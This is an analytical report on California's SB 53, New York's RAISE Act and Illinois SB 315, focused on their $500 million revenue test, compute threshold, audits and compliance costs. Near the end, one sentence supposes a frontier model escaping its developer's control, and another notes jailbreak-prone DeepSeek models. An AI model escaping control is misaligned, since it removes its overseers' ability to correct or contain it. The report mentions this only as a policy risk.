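A third possible reason is that the cost test would have been hard to apply, and Hochul's approval memo is sometimes read this way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the memo's objection that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". That objection is about vague duties and doesn't mention how the bill measured size.

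The cost test did have practical problems. It counted only the "final training run", priced at the average published rate for cloud computing when training began, and each developer made its own "reasonable" assessment. A run of 30 million chip-hours would cost $60 million at $2 an hour, leaving the model exempt, but $120 million at $4 an hour, which would bring it under the law. Developers and regulators could have argued about which published prices to average and which stage of training was final. Revenue is easier to look up, at least for a company with audited accounts. This may have influenced the negotiators, but the public record doesn't show that it did. The simplest explanation is that New York adopted the revenue test along with the rest of California's text.

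### What depends on size in New York

New York divides the duties between large and smaller developers as California does, and adds a form of registration for the large ones. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

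The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, three contacts and owners. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or has done so in the past five years. If the company or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer must name only owners of 50 percent or more, so a company with widely held shares may have none to name. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the details materially change.

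The ownership list could help the office decide whether an investor controls a developer, in which case the investor's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold. But only companies that already accept they are large have to file one. A laboratory with $50 million in revenue that says its rich investor doesn't control it files no list, so the office has nothing to check that claim against.

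Large developers pay for the office in "pro rata shares", but the Act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to, so the office will have to choose. If the office cost $6 million a year and six developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just over the revenue line and a trivial amount for Google. The smaller company would pay less if shares were based on revenue.

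The office must also publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so outsiders can see which companies have accepted the heavier duties. The state has no equivalent list of smaller frontier developers. It may learn of such a company only when the company releases a model or reports an incident.

After a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, or about $365,000 for a full year. That clause refers to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. The term presumably means a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since nobody else has to file a statement.

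New York's main penalty clause names only large frontier developers, as California's does. The state also lacks the special whistleblower protections that give smaller developers in California one reason to comply. The original Act let the Attorney General seek court orders as well as penalties, but the amended clause mentions only penalties. A separate section preserves remedies under other laws.

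### The university exemption

Both versions exempt universities. The original did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. The amended Act exempts only accredited institutions in New York State, and only for academic research on AI models, but it exempts them from every requirement, including incident reports. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-supported research consortium.

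The exemption matters more under a revenue test. Without it, a university that takes in $4 billion a year from tuition, hospitals and research grants would count as a large frontier developer if it trained a frontier model, even if the model earned nothing and cost much less than $100 million. Few universities can afford a run of 10^26 operations, so for now the exemption protects hardly anyone.

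Under the original Act, if a developer transferred all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer took over the duties of a large developer. The amended Act drops this rule and defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. Suppose a university trains a frontier model for research and sells it outright to a company that has never trained a model. The university is exempt, and the company can argue that it isn't a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

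### Registration and rules before 1 January 2027

New York has mostly finished preparing to register large developers. According to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), Hochul announced on 21 September 2026 that registration would open in November, and she was considering extending the law to require emergency shutdown mechanisms. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that the first full-time hire at the new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), was Marc Gilman, its deputy director for the RAISE Act.

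The registration portal has since opened, and large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register through it by 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state may take action against companies that don't register, though a spokesperson declined to explain how. The governor also launched a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks.

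DIGIT can make rules to implement the Act, whereas California's agencies are mostly limited to recommending changes to the legislature. DIGIT could define "gross revenues" and "control", which the Act leaves undefined. It may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Because that clause isn't limited to large developers, New York could ask smaller frontier developers for more than seven basic items without a new statute, although the penalty clause still wouldn't apply to them. DIGIT probably can't change the $500 million figure, because the legislature wrote it into the definition.

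So far the department seems to have relied on guidance. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide from late November 2026, mentions no adopted regulation. It cites guidance that large developers should file their internal-use summaries within 30 days after each quarter ends, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. The guide also says the Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

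### Illinois adds a yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law's definitions closely follow those of California and New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and its revenue test is the same.

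The size classes appeared in Illinois before legislators attached the audit to them. In February 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced an earlier bill that separated large frontier developers from the rest, but the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) doesn't mention audits. A parallel House bill on the Illinois General Assembly's website, though, proposed audits for large developers. California's legislature had dropped a similar audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

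As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section, which covers the safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

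The auditor needs relevant expertise, including experience working with specialists in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must provide all material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies.

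The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. In California, outsiders can read a developer's promise to test each model for biological risks but can't easily find out whether it ran the tests, whereas an auditor in Illinois can ask for the results.

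The audit examines only whether a developer followed the Act and its own framework. As in California, the law sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company with a weak one could pass. The audit might even encourage developers to promise less, because an outsider will now check each promise.

### How the audit raises the stakes at $500 million

In California, a company that crosses the revenue line mainly has to write documents and follow them, and its own staff can do most of that work. In Illinois, it must also pay an outside firm for an audit every year, give the firm access to its records and publish the auditor's findings. If an audit cost $2 million (a made-up figure), a developer whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would go from paying nothing to paying the full amount.

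Illinois also attaches other obligations to the revenue line. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, renew it every year and pay a share of the costs of running the Act. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same penalties as New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalties apply only to large developers, and failing to have an audit counts as a violation.

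Large companies can more easily bear a fixed cost like an audit, which is a reasonable argument for exempting small ones. But independent checks may be most useful at a young company that is releasing models quickly and has few safety staff. The Illinois Act doesn't require anyone outside such a company to examine its safety work. The Act contains no findings and no explanation of why a figure that California chose for publication duties should also determine who needs an audit.

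Disputes about the revenue line also matter more in Illinois because crossing it triggers an audit. Like the other two states, Illinois leaves "gross revenues" and "control" undefined. A company with revenue near $500 million could avoid an audit by arguing that an investor doesn't control it, or by delaying a large contract until January. An auditor wouldn't catch this, because a company hires one only after accepting that it is large.

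Larkspur's revenue was $620 million in 2027, so it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. It needs a framework that day, but the audit duty doesn't start until 31 March, and the Act sets no date by which the auditor must finish. Larkspur's revenue then falls to $450 million in 2028, so it is a smaller developer again on 1 January 2029.

If the auditor delivers a critical report in February 2029, Larkspur can argue that it needn't publish the report, because the duty to publish applies to "the large frontier developer", which it no longer is. It also doesn't need a second audit to check whether it has fixed the problems. If its revenue recovers and it becomes large again in 2030, the audit duty returns at once, because the 90 days run only from when a developer "first qualifies".

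## Which developers escape the revenue test, and could others join them?

Under the revenue test in all three state laws, developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations escape the heavier duties if their revenue is $500 million or less. Developers seldom publish their training compute and private companies seldom publish their accounts, so most of the companies people name as examples are unconfirmed.

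### Evidence that a developer is above 10^26

The first known model above the compute threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Singer and Phillips-Robins's *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) reports that by October 2025 outside analysts had added a few more, including recent OpenAI models, and it expected other major laboratories to cross the threshold soon. Neither xAI nor OpenAI escapes the revenue test. OpenAI's own revenue is far above $500 million, and xAI counts as large at least through its connection with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

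Many of these placements are estimates. To find models that might exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, Epoch AI looked for models whose scores on standard tests matched those of models with known compute, and it also searched two Chinese leaderboards. This method only works on models that outsiders can test, so it misses laboratories that release nothing. Those laboratories are also the most likely to have no revenue, so the developers that most clearly escape the revenue test are the hardest to identify.

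SB 53 touches on this problem. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, according to the text in AGORA. Outsiders can't verify either number for a private laboratory with no product.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. The company meets the low-revenue half of the description. It had no product or revenue and was valued at $32 billion when the chipmaker Nvidia announced an investment on 27 July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). It has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Senator Wiener told the Assembly committee that few laboratories can afford a training run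 of 10^26 operations, but the money SSI has raised would pay for 100 of them at Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million each.

The evidence that it has done one is indirect. In October 2025 the news site Transformer wrote that the company was "thought to be" performing large training runs. Sutskever's public position gives some reason for doubt. According to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), he has argued that AI has moved from an era when developers could rely on more data and chips to one that depends on new ideas. A laboratory that believes this might spend its first two years on smaller experiments. When the Nvidia deal came, the company announced that its research was now "worth scaling" and that it would have ten times as much computing power within 12 months, which suggests that its largest runs were still ahead.

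A tenfold increase in computing power would take many laboratories over the compute threshold. If Safe Superintelligence's largest earlier run used 2 × 10^25 operations (an invented figure), a run of the same length on ten times the computing power would use 2 × 10^26. The company would become a frontier developer on the first day of that run if it intended the run to reach that total.

Unless an investor's revenue counts as its own, the company will almost certainly spend 2027 in the lower tier, or outside the law altogether if it hasn't crossed 10^26 operations. Its status that year depends on its 2026 revenue, and in August 2026 Globes reported signs that a first product might be near. Even if it had started selling in September, it would have needed to earn more than $500 million in four months to enter the upper tier.

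New York's original cost test might have treated Safe Superintelligence differently. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* argued in October 2025 that a test based on spending would reach developers that make large training runs without generating revenue, and gave the company as the example. The argument is sound about the kind of company a cost test covers, because a laboratory has to pay for the computing power to train a large model whether or not it has customers.

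It is less certain that the original Act would have covered this company, because total spending alone was not enough. The company also needed at least one model large enough to count as a frontier model. A laboratory that spent $500 million on 50 experiments of $10 million each would not have had one. The Act's main duties were also tied to release. A developer needed a written safety protocol before it deployed a frontier model, so a laboratory that released nothing could have gone without one. New York's switch to revenue therefore weakened its authority over companies like Safe Superintelligence from their first release onward, but probably changed little before that.

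### Other start-ups, Mistral and the Chinese developers

Two other American laboratories are candidates because of their funding. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and Reflection AI, founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, each raised about $2 billion in a single round in 2025. At $70 million a run, either sum would pay for 28 runs of 10^26 operations, but raising the money doesn't show that either company has spent it on one large model. Thinking Machines' first product helps customers adapt other developers' open-weight models, which takes far less computing power than training a frontier model. Both companies belong on the list of suspected cases until there is better evidence about their training runs.

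The French developer Mistral may never enter the gap, because it has an established business selling models to companies and governments. If its annual revenue passes $500 million before it starts a run above 10^26, it will go straight into the upper tier the following January or when the run starts, whichever is later. It would enter the gap only if its compute grew faster than its sales. A start-up that trains first and sells later always passes through the gap.

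The revenue test made no difference to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that California's trade groups cited against SB 53, when the law passed, because its models were below the compute threshold. Singer and Phillips-Robins report that its latest models were under 10^26 operations in October 2025. DeepSeek had published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 for anyone to estimate the computing used to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word). V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the threshold. The same formula gives about 3 × 10^24 for Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens.

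Both figures are more than a year old, and either company may have trained a much larger model since. They still weaken the trade groups' argument, because the compute threshold would have left DeepSeek out even if California had deleted the $500 million revenue test. Leaving DeepSeek out may matter for safety, since Singer and Phillips-Robins report that US government testers found its models much easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American ones.

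Foreign developers aren't exempt, because the three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). If DeepSeek or Moonshot trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, its revenue will decide its tier, just as an American company's would. But a state may find it hard to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States.

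### Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is an example of how the test lags behind a company's growth. Its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing made its earlier revenue public. The table uses each year's revenue from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* to apply SB 53's test to the following year, as if the law had always existed and Anthropic had already begun training a model above 10^26 operations.

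| Calendar year | Anthropic's revenue | Tier in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | Lower, throughout 2024 |
| 2024 | $386 million | Lower, throughout 2025 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Upper, throughout 2026 |

Anthropic would therefore have been a smaller frontier developer during 2025. It earned $1.16 billion in the first half of that year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, including $787 million in the second quarter, according to Fortune (2026). That leaves about $373 million for the first quarter, so its revenue for the year probably passed the $500 million threshold for a large developer in April. It would have kept its lighter duties for another eight months and finished the year with revenue nine times the threshold.

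A test of current sales would have moved Anthropic into the higher tier sooner. Its annualised run rate, which scales recent sales up to a full year, had reached $1 billion by the end of 2024, according to the investment firm InterCapital, so by that measure Anthropic began 2025 at twice the qualifying size. But a company can choose a flattering month to calculate its run rate, and no auditor has to approve the result. The calendar-year rule gives companies more certainty, but it lags furthest behind their current sales when they grow quickly, as Anthropic did when it grew twelvefold in a year.

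The filing also shows that a company with little revenue can have large resources. Anthropic's operating loss in 2024 was $2.98 billion, so it spent about $3.4 billion in the year that would have qualified it as small. In the first half of 2025 it spent $2.33 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. A company with that budget could easily have paid for a safety framework and an audit. The revenue test would still have exempted it, even though the argument that start-ups lack resources would not have applied.

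In practice, Anthropic never escaped SB 53's revenue test, because the relevant revenue figure was already $4.59 billion when the law's requirements began on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had also been publishing a safety framework voluntarily since 2023. The next company to grow this fast may not be as willing to publish one, and it would then be in the lighter tier while its user numbers were rising fastest.

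### How many developers could follow

The number of models above 10^26 will grow even if the laws don't change. Writing about the Illinois Act in July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring said that unnamed analysts projected about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The numbers match Epoch AI's median forecast from May 2025, which was about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

Epoch AI built the forecast by projecting the size of the largest training run each year, then estimating how many other models would fall at various distances below it. Its median scenario assumes that the compute in the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year and that the number of notable models published each year grows by 18 percent. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

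| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off after current projects | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

Crowell & Moring also wrote that only a handful of models exceeded the threshold in July 2026. That would put the count near the conservative scenario, unless the firm was repeating older information.

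A second forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), relies mainly on Epoch AI's dataset, so it isn't independent evidence. It projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI's forecast counts models, so the number of developers in the gap depends partly on how many models each one trains. If each developer trained ten of the 235 models, there would be about 24 developers, and if each trained three, there would be about 78. If 15 of them had revenue above $500 million in either case, the gap would contain about 9 or 63 developers. The forecast doesn't show which figure is closer, and it doesn't predict developers' revenue.

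The forecast also leaves out some of the developers that matter most here, because it covers only publicly known models that are notable, for example for setting a record or being widely cited. It would not include an unreleased model at Safe Superintelligence. Epoch AI expects the projection to fall further below the true total as frontier models move further past 10^26, because fewer models of that size will be notable.

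The forecast does suggest that most newcomers to the gap would be well behind the frontier, unlike the laboratories that worry people today. If the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, the largest in February 2028 would be about 100 times as large as the largest in February 2025, when Grok-3 crossed the line. By 2030, a run of 10^26 operations would be less than a thousandth the size of the largest and would cost roughly $10 million, based on Heim and Koessler's figures for cost and falling chip prices.

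That fits the Legislature's wish to spare "smaller companies behind the frontier", but those companies' models could still be harmful. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 would probably be more capable than Grok-3 was in 2025, because algorithms will have improved. Governments and companies may or may not have better defences against misuse by then.

Epoch AI concludes that regulators will either have to cope with many more qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would leave fewer frontier developers below the revenue test, but only because some would no longer count as frontier developers. If California raised the threshold to 10^27 operations, a start-up with a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would lose even its duty to report disasters. The state's Department of Technology is due to make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027.

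### Money that may not count as revenue

Whether a company falls below the $500 million threshold depends partly on what it can leave out of "gross revenues", a term none of the three laws defines.

Investment normally doesn't count as revenue, but that rule is harder to apply when an investor is also a customer. Suppose an insurance company pays Larkspur, the imaginary start-up with a frontier model, $200 million for shares and receives three years of free access to the model in the same deal. If the shares are worth only $120 million, the other $80 million looks like payment for a service. The Attorney General could argue that it counts as revenue, however it is labeled in the contract.

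The revenue test seems to treat donations differently from investment, a difference that the laws' purpose doesn't explain. American non-profit organisations normally record gifts and grants as revenue. A charity that received $600 million in donations and trained a frontier model would therefore seem to be a large frontier developer, even if it gave the model away, while a start-up that raised the same amount from investors for an identical training run would be a smaller one.

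Selling through other companies can change how much revenue a developer records. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run for their cloud customers (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Suppose customers spend $600 million on Larkspur's model through such a marketplace, which keeps a quarter. If accounting rules treat Larkspur as the seller, it records $600 million in revenue and counts the marketplace's share as a cost. If they treat the marketplace as the seller, Larkspur records only the $450 million it receives. The treatment depends mainly on who controls the service before the customer gets it, so the wording of a distribution contract can put the same business above or below the revenue threshold.

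A model that a company uses only internally, for example to build a better model, earns nothing directly, which helps a laboratory with no other business stay below the revenue threshold. A company that already sells something else doesn't benefit in this way, because the test counts all of its revenue.

### When an investor's revenue counts

Whether a rich backer puts a laboratory in the upper tier depends on the word "control", which is undefined. US securities regulation defines an affiliate in nearly the same way, and it defines "control" as the power to direct a company's management and policies through voting shares, a contract or other means. A court could reasonably borrow that meaning. A majority of the votes would then normally be enough and a small stake would not, while the effect of a large minority stake would depend on what other powers came with it.

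SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026 and earns billions of dollars a year from rocket launches and satellite internet, so the heavier duties apply whether xAI is a subsidiary or has been completely absorbed. If it is a subsidiary, SpaceX controls it and the revenue of both counts; if it has been absorbed, SpaceX is the frontier developer. Daily Sabah now lists SpaceX itself among Anthropic's AI rivals.

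xAI would probably have met the revenue test even before the takeover. The person who controls two affiliates can be an individual, so if Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX's revenue already counted towards xAI's total while they were legally separate. The timing of the takeover wouldn't matter either, because the two would have been affiliates throughout the preceding year. xAI may also have passed $500 million without SpaceX's revenue, since it had merged with the social network X in 2025.

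The same logic would apply to DeepSeek if it trained a model above 10^26 operations. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that financed it. If he controls both, the fund's revenue counts toward the test. Someone would then have to decide what counts as a hedge fund's gross revenue. A fund manager's fees clearly do, but profits on its clients' investments probably don't, because they belong to the clients. In a good year, including those profits could add more than $500 million.

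**Anthropic and its cloud partners.** Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders, and Anthropic also depends on them for cloud services and sales. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services and about $114.5 billion on Google's over the next seven to ten years. Both companies resell Claude and compete with it.

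None of this necessarily amounts to control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". A company owned by the seven co-founders will have 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will elect a majority of the board. Anyone looking for who controls Anthropic would therefore find the founders and the trust, not the two companies that supply much of its money and computing power.

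Whether Amazon or Google controls Anthropic no longer affects Anthropic's tier, because its own revenue is so high. In the 2025 example, control by either company would have made Anthropic a large frontier developer from the start of the year, even though it earned only $386 million in 2024. Other laboratories can use the same kind of structure. A start-up could raise $20 billion from a cloud company in exchange for non-voting shares and still count none of the cloud company's revenue.

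The affiliate rule could matter most for Safe Superintelligence, because either of two investors would put the company in the upper tier if that investor controlled it. Alphabet, Google's parent, is a shareholder and has supplied the chips the company used until now, according to Exame. Nvidia has since taken a stake of undisclosed size and given the company access to its newest computing platform. Before agreeing, Nvidia got a rare look at the company's secret research.

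Inspecting research before investing is ordinary caution, and supplying chips doesn't by itself let a company choose what its customer builds. Having two rival suppliers also makes it harder for either to dictate terms. A contract that let an investor veto training runs or appoint the chief executive would suggest control. Without evidence of such a contract, the most natural reading is that neither company's revenue counts.

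The rule is also weak when ownership is widely spread. Suppose Larkspur splits into a research company, which trains the models, and a sales company, which runs the chatbot under licence. The same 40 investors receive shares in both, and none holds more than 6 percent. The sales company takes in $2 billion a year and pays the research company $400 million for the licence. The sales company isn't a frontier developer because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The research company is a frontier developer, but its revenue is below the threshold, and it can argue that nobody controls both companies. The state would have to show that the investors act as a group, or that the licence gives one company power over the other. The split would be expensive and awkward to run, especially for founders who want to keep control of both companies.

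### Chosen gaps and deliberate avoidance

The September hearing and the Act's findings show that California's Legislature knew its test would leave out frontier developers with low revenue. The year's delay also follows from the Act's plain wording. A company that falls into either gap hasn't evaded the law. The Legislature's intention is less clear for minority investors, because it chose a test of control but didn't say how much influence counts as control.

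Avoidance means arranging a company's affairs to stay below the revenue line, and none of the companies above is a documented case of it. Safe Superintelligence planned from its founding in 2024 to do without ordinary products, before Wiener had introduced SB 53. Anthropic's non-voting shares don't help it under the revenue test, and the company says it needs to concentrate control to reduce AI's risks. xAI's takeover moved it closer to a company with high revenue, which a company trying to avoid the test would not want.

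Companies would most likely avoid the test by changing how they account for money they have already received, which would be much cheaper than giving up sales. No sensible company would turn away $100 million in sales to escape an audit that costs a few million. But a company with $520 million in sales could renegotiate a marketplace contract so that it records only its own share, or give an investor slightly weaker voting rights. Each step might also have an ordinary business reason, so it would be hard to prove that the company meant to avoid the test.

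The states are also poorly placed to notice an incorrect revenue figure, since developers below the revenue threshold don't have to file a disclosure statement. A company that decides its revenue was $490 million doesn't have to send anyone its accounts or explain its reasoning. Unless the company is preparing to go public, as Anthropic was, the state may learn the real figure only from an investigation or a whistleblower.

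## Does a revenue test protect small developers?

The compute threshold already exempts every small company that trains no model using more than 10^26 operations. The revenue test therefore protects small developers only if some of them can afford a training run of that size but would struggle to pay for compliance.

### What a run of 10^26 operations costs

Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training large models, performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If a run achieves 40 percent of that peak rate, each chip does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, and 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly 32,500 chips running continuously for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

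The table repeats the calculation for the newer B200 chip and for 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but about twice as fast. The hourly rental prices are assumptions, and every row uses the same 40 percent figure.

| Chip and precision | Peak operations per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Assumed rent per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 trillion | 70 million | $2 | $140 million |
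| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | 35 million | $2 | $70 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 trillion | 31 million | $4 | $123 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 trillion | 15 million | $4 | $62 million |

The B200 saves less money than its speed suggests, because it costs more to rent. At about $4.55 an hour, training on it would be no cheaper than training on an H100 at $2. Precision affects the cost more. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" regardless of precision, so a developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic can reach the threshold for about half the money. In practice the saving is smaller, because developers usually keep some steps at higher precision. Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million falls within the table's range.

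Besides renting computing power for the final training run, a laboratory pays for researchers, data, experiments and failed runs. In a statement reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, Senator Wiener wrote that companies above the threshold were spending "hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. He argued that the bill, which did not yet have a revenue test, would apply only to well-resourced companies. If he was right, the revenue test added later could exempt very few start-ups.

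### Who is left to protect

A start-up that builds a legal assistant on top of Claude, or adapts an open-weight model for hospitals, uses far fewer than 10^26 operations. The low-revenue companies that do reach that number are investor-funded laboratories with few customers, which may include Safe Superintelligence, and young companies whose sales are still smaller than their training budgets.

These companies have little revenue and sometimes few employees, but they aren't poor. A company that spends $140 million on one training run must have raised at least that much, and probably several times more. Wiener was right at the September hearing that start-ups lack the resources of Google or Meta, but their resources should be compared with the cost of complying.

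The strain on staff is a better argument for the exemption than the expense. If the heavier duties occupy ten people, a laboratory with 50 employees loses a fifth of its staff to compliance, while a company with 5,000 loses 0.2%. The laboratory also can't quickly hire replacements who understand frontier models.

A revenue test also protects a successful company only briefly. Larkspur, the imaginary start-up with a frontier model, had lighter duties for only one year before its revenue passed the threshold.

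### What the heavier duties cost

The revenue test exempts a company only from the duties that the upper tier adds. Larkspur must publish the basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents whatever its revenue, and neither costs much in a year without an incident.

The cost of the remaining duties depends heavily on how a developer meets them. None of the state laws sets a minimum standard for a safety framework, so a company could write a thin framework in a few weeks and promise very little testing. A company that seriously tests each model for biological and cyber risks needs specialists, though it might have hired them even without a law. The budget below is invented and assumes that Larkspur takes the duties seriously and that each employee costs $500,000 a year.

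| Yearly cost to Larkspur | Amount | Share of a $140 million run |
|---|---|---|
| Five staff to write, review and follow the safety framework | $2.5 million | 1.8% |
| Outside specialists to test for catastrophic risks | $2 million | 1.4% |
| Internal-use summaries, the anonymous channel and legal advice | $0.5 million | 0.4% |
| Independent audit, required only in Illinois | $2 million | 1.4% |
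| Total | $7 million | 5% |

If the run cost $70 million instead, the share would be 10 percent. If the duties also cost twice as much, it would be 20 percent, which would matter to an investor. But a company's decision to attempt a frontier model would still depend on the price of chips rather than the duties, unless the duties cost far more than this.

American securities law offers a rough check because its audit rules have been in force long enough for people to measure their cost. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to assess their internal financial controls and an outside auditor to examine that assessment. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) cites a trade association's figures that compliance costs the average multibillion-dollar company about 0.5 percent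 of revenue, and small companies up to nearly 3 percent. At those rates, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would pay $2.5 million or $15 million, about 2 or 11 percent of the cost of a $140 million training run. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because a financial audit is a different job from an AI safety audit.

A laboratory funded by investors pays for compliance from the same money that buys its chips, so the cost should be compared with its spending rather than its revenue. Larkspur's $7 million in compliance costs would have been 0.2 percent of the roughly $3.4 billion that Anthropic spent in 2024, when Anthropic's revenue would have qualified it as small. People who defend the revenue test tend to compare the cost with revenue, which is the right comparison for a business that pays for compliance out of sales. By that measure, $7 million is 23 percent of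 Larkspur's $30 million in sales, but less than 0.1 percent of the $8 billion in revenue at the imaginary company Northgate.

This kind of budget also leaves out the cost of delay. If Larkspur spends $10 million a month and a risk assessment delays a release by four weeks, the wait costs more than everything in the table. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to wait for any particular result, but a developer that has promised in its framework to finish certain tests before release must do so.

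### The economic case for exempting small firms

The standard argument for exemptions starts from fixed costs. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, writes the total cost of a regulation to a firm as a fixed cost plus a part that grows with the firm's size. Divide by size, and the fixed part shrinks as the firm grows:

Average cost = (fixed cost ÷ size) + (variable cost ÷ size)

Bradford then compares costs with benefits, which he says usually grow roughly in proportion to the size of the firm. A factory with twice the output produces about twice the smoke, so regulating it does about twice as much good. Suppose regulating a firm produces 3 cents of benefit per dollar of its revenue, and costs 1 cent per dollar plus a fixed $7 million. The remaining 2 cents per dollar cover the fixed cost only if the firm's revenue is at least $350 million. Below that, the rule does more harm than good, so exempting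 those firms makes society better off, even though the rule is worthwhile for larger firms.

For frontier AI, the argument depends on whether the benefits grow with revenue. Suppose a safety framework lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The framework is worth $10 million a year, more than the $7 million it costs, whether the company earns $30 million or $8 billion. If it lowers the chance by only one in ten thousand, it is worth $1 million a year at either company, and neither should have to write one.

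Bradford's assumption holds only partly for the harms that the state laws target. Some of the danger grows with a company's customer base. A chatbot with 100 million users gives criminals more chances than one with 50,000, and revenue is a rough guide to the number of users. But a thief can steal a model's parameters, or the model can escape its developer's control, before anyone has bought access to it.

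Bradford becomes more cautious once he adds practical complications, such as the cost of administering an exemption. He also notes that small firms can lower their fixed costs by buying from specialists, who spread the expense over many clients. His example is the ready-made pension plan, which costs less than one designed for a single employer. Small AI developers can save in a similar way, because the state laws make large developers publish their frameworks, and a start-up can adapt one instead of writing its own from scratch. The three laws are so alike that one document could probably satisfy all of them.

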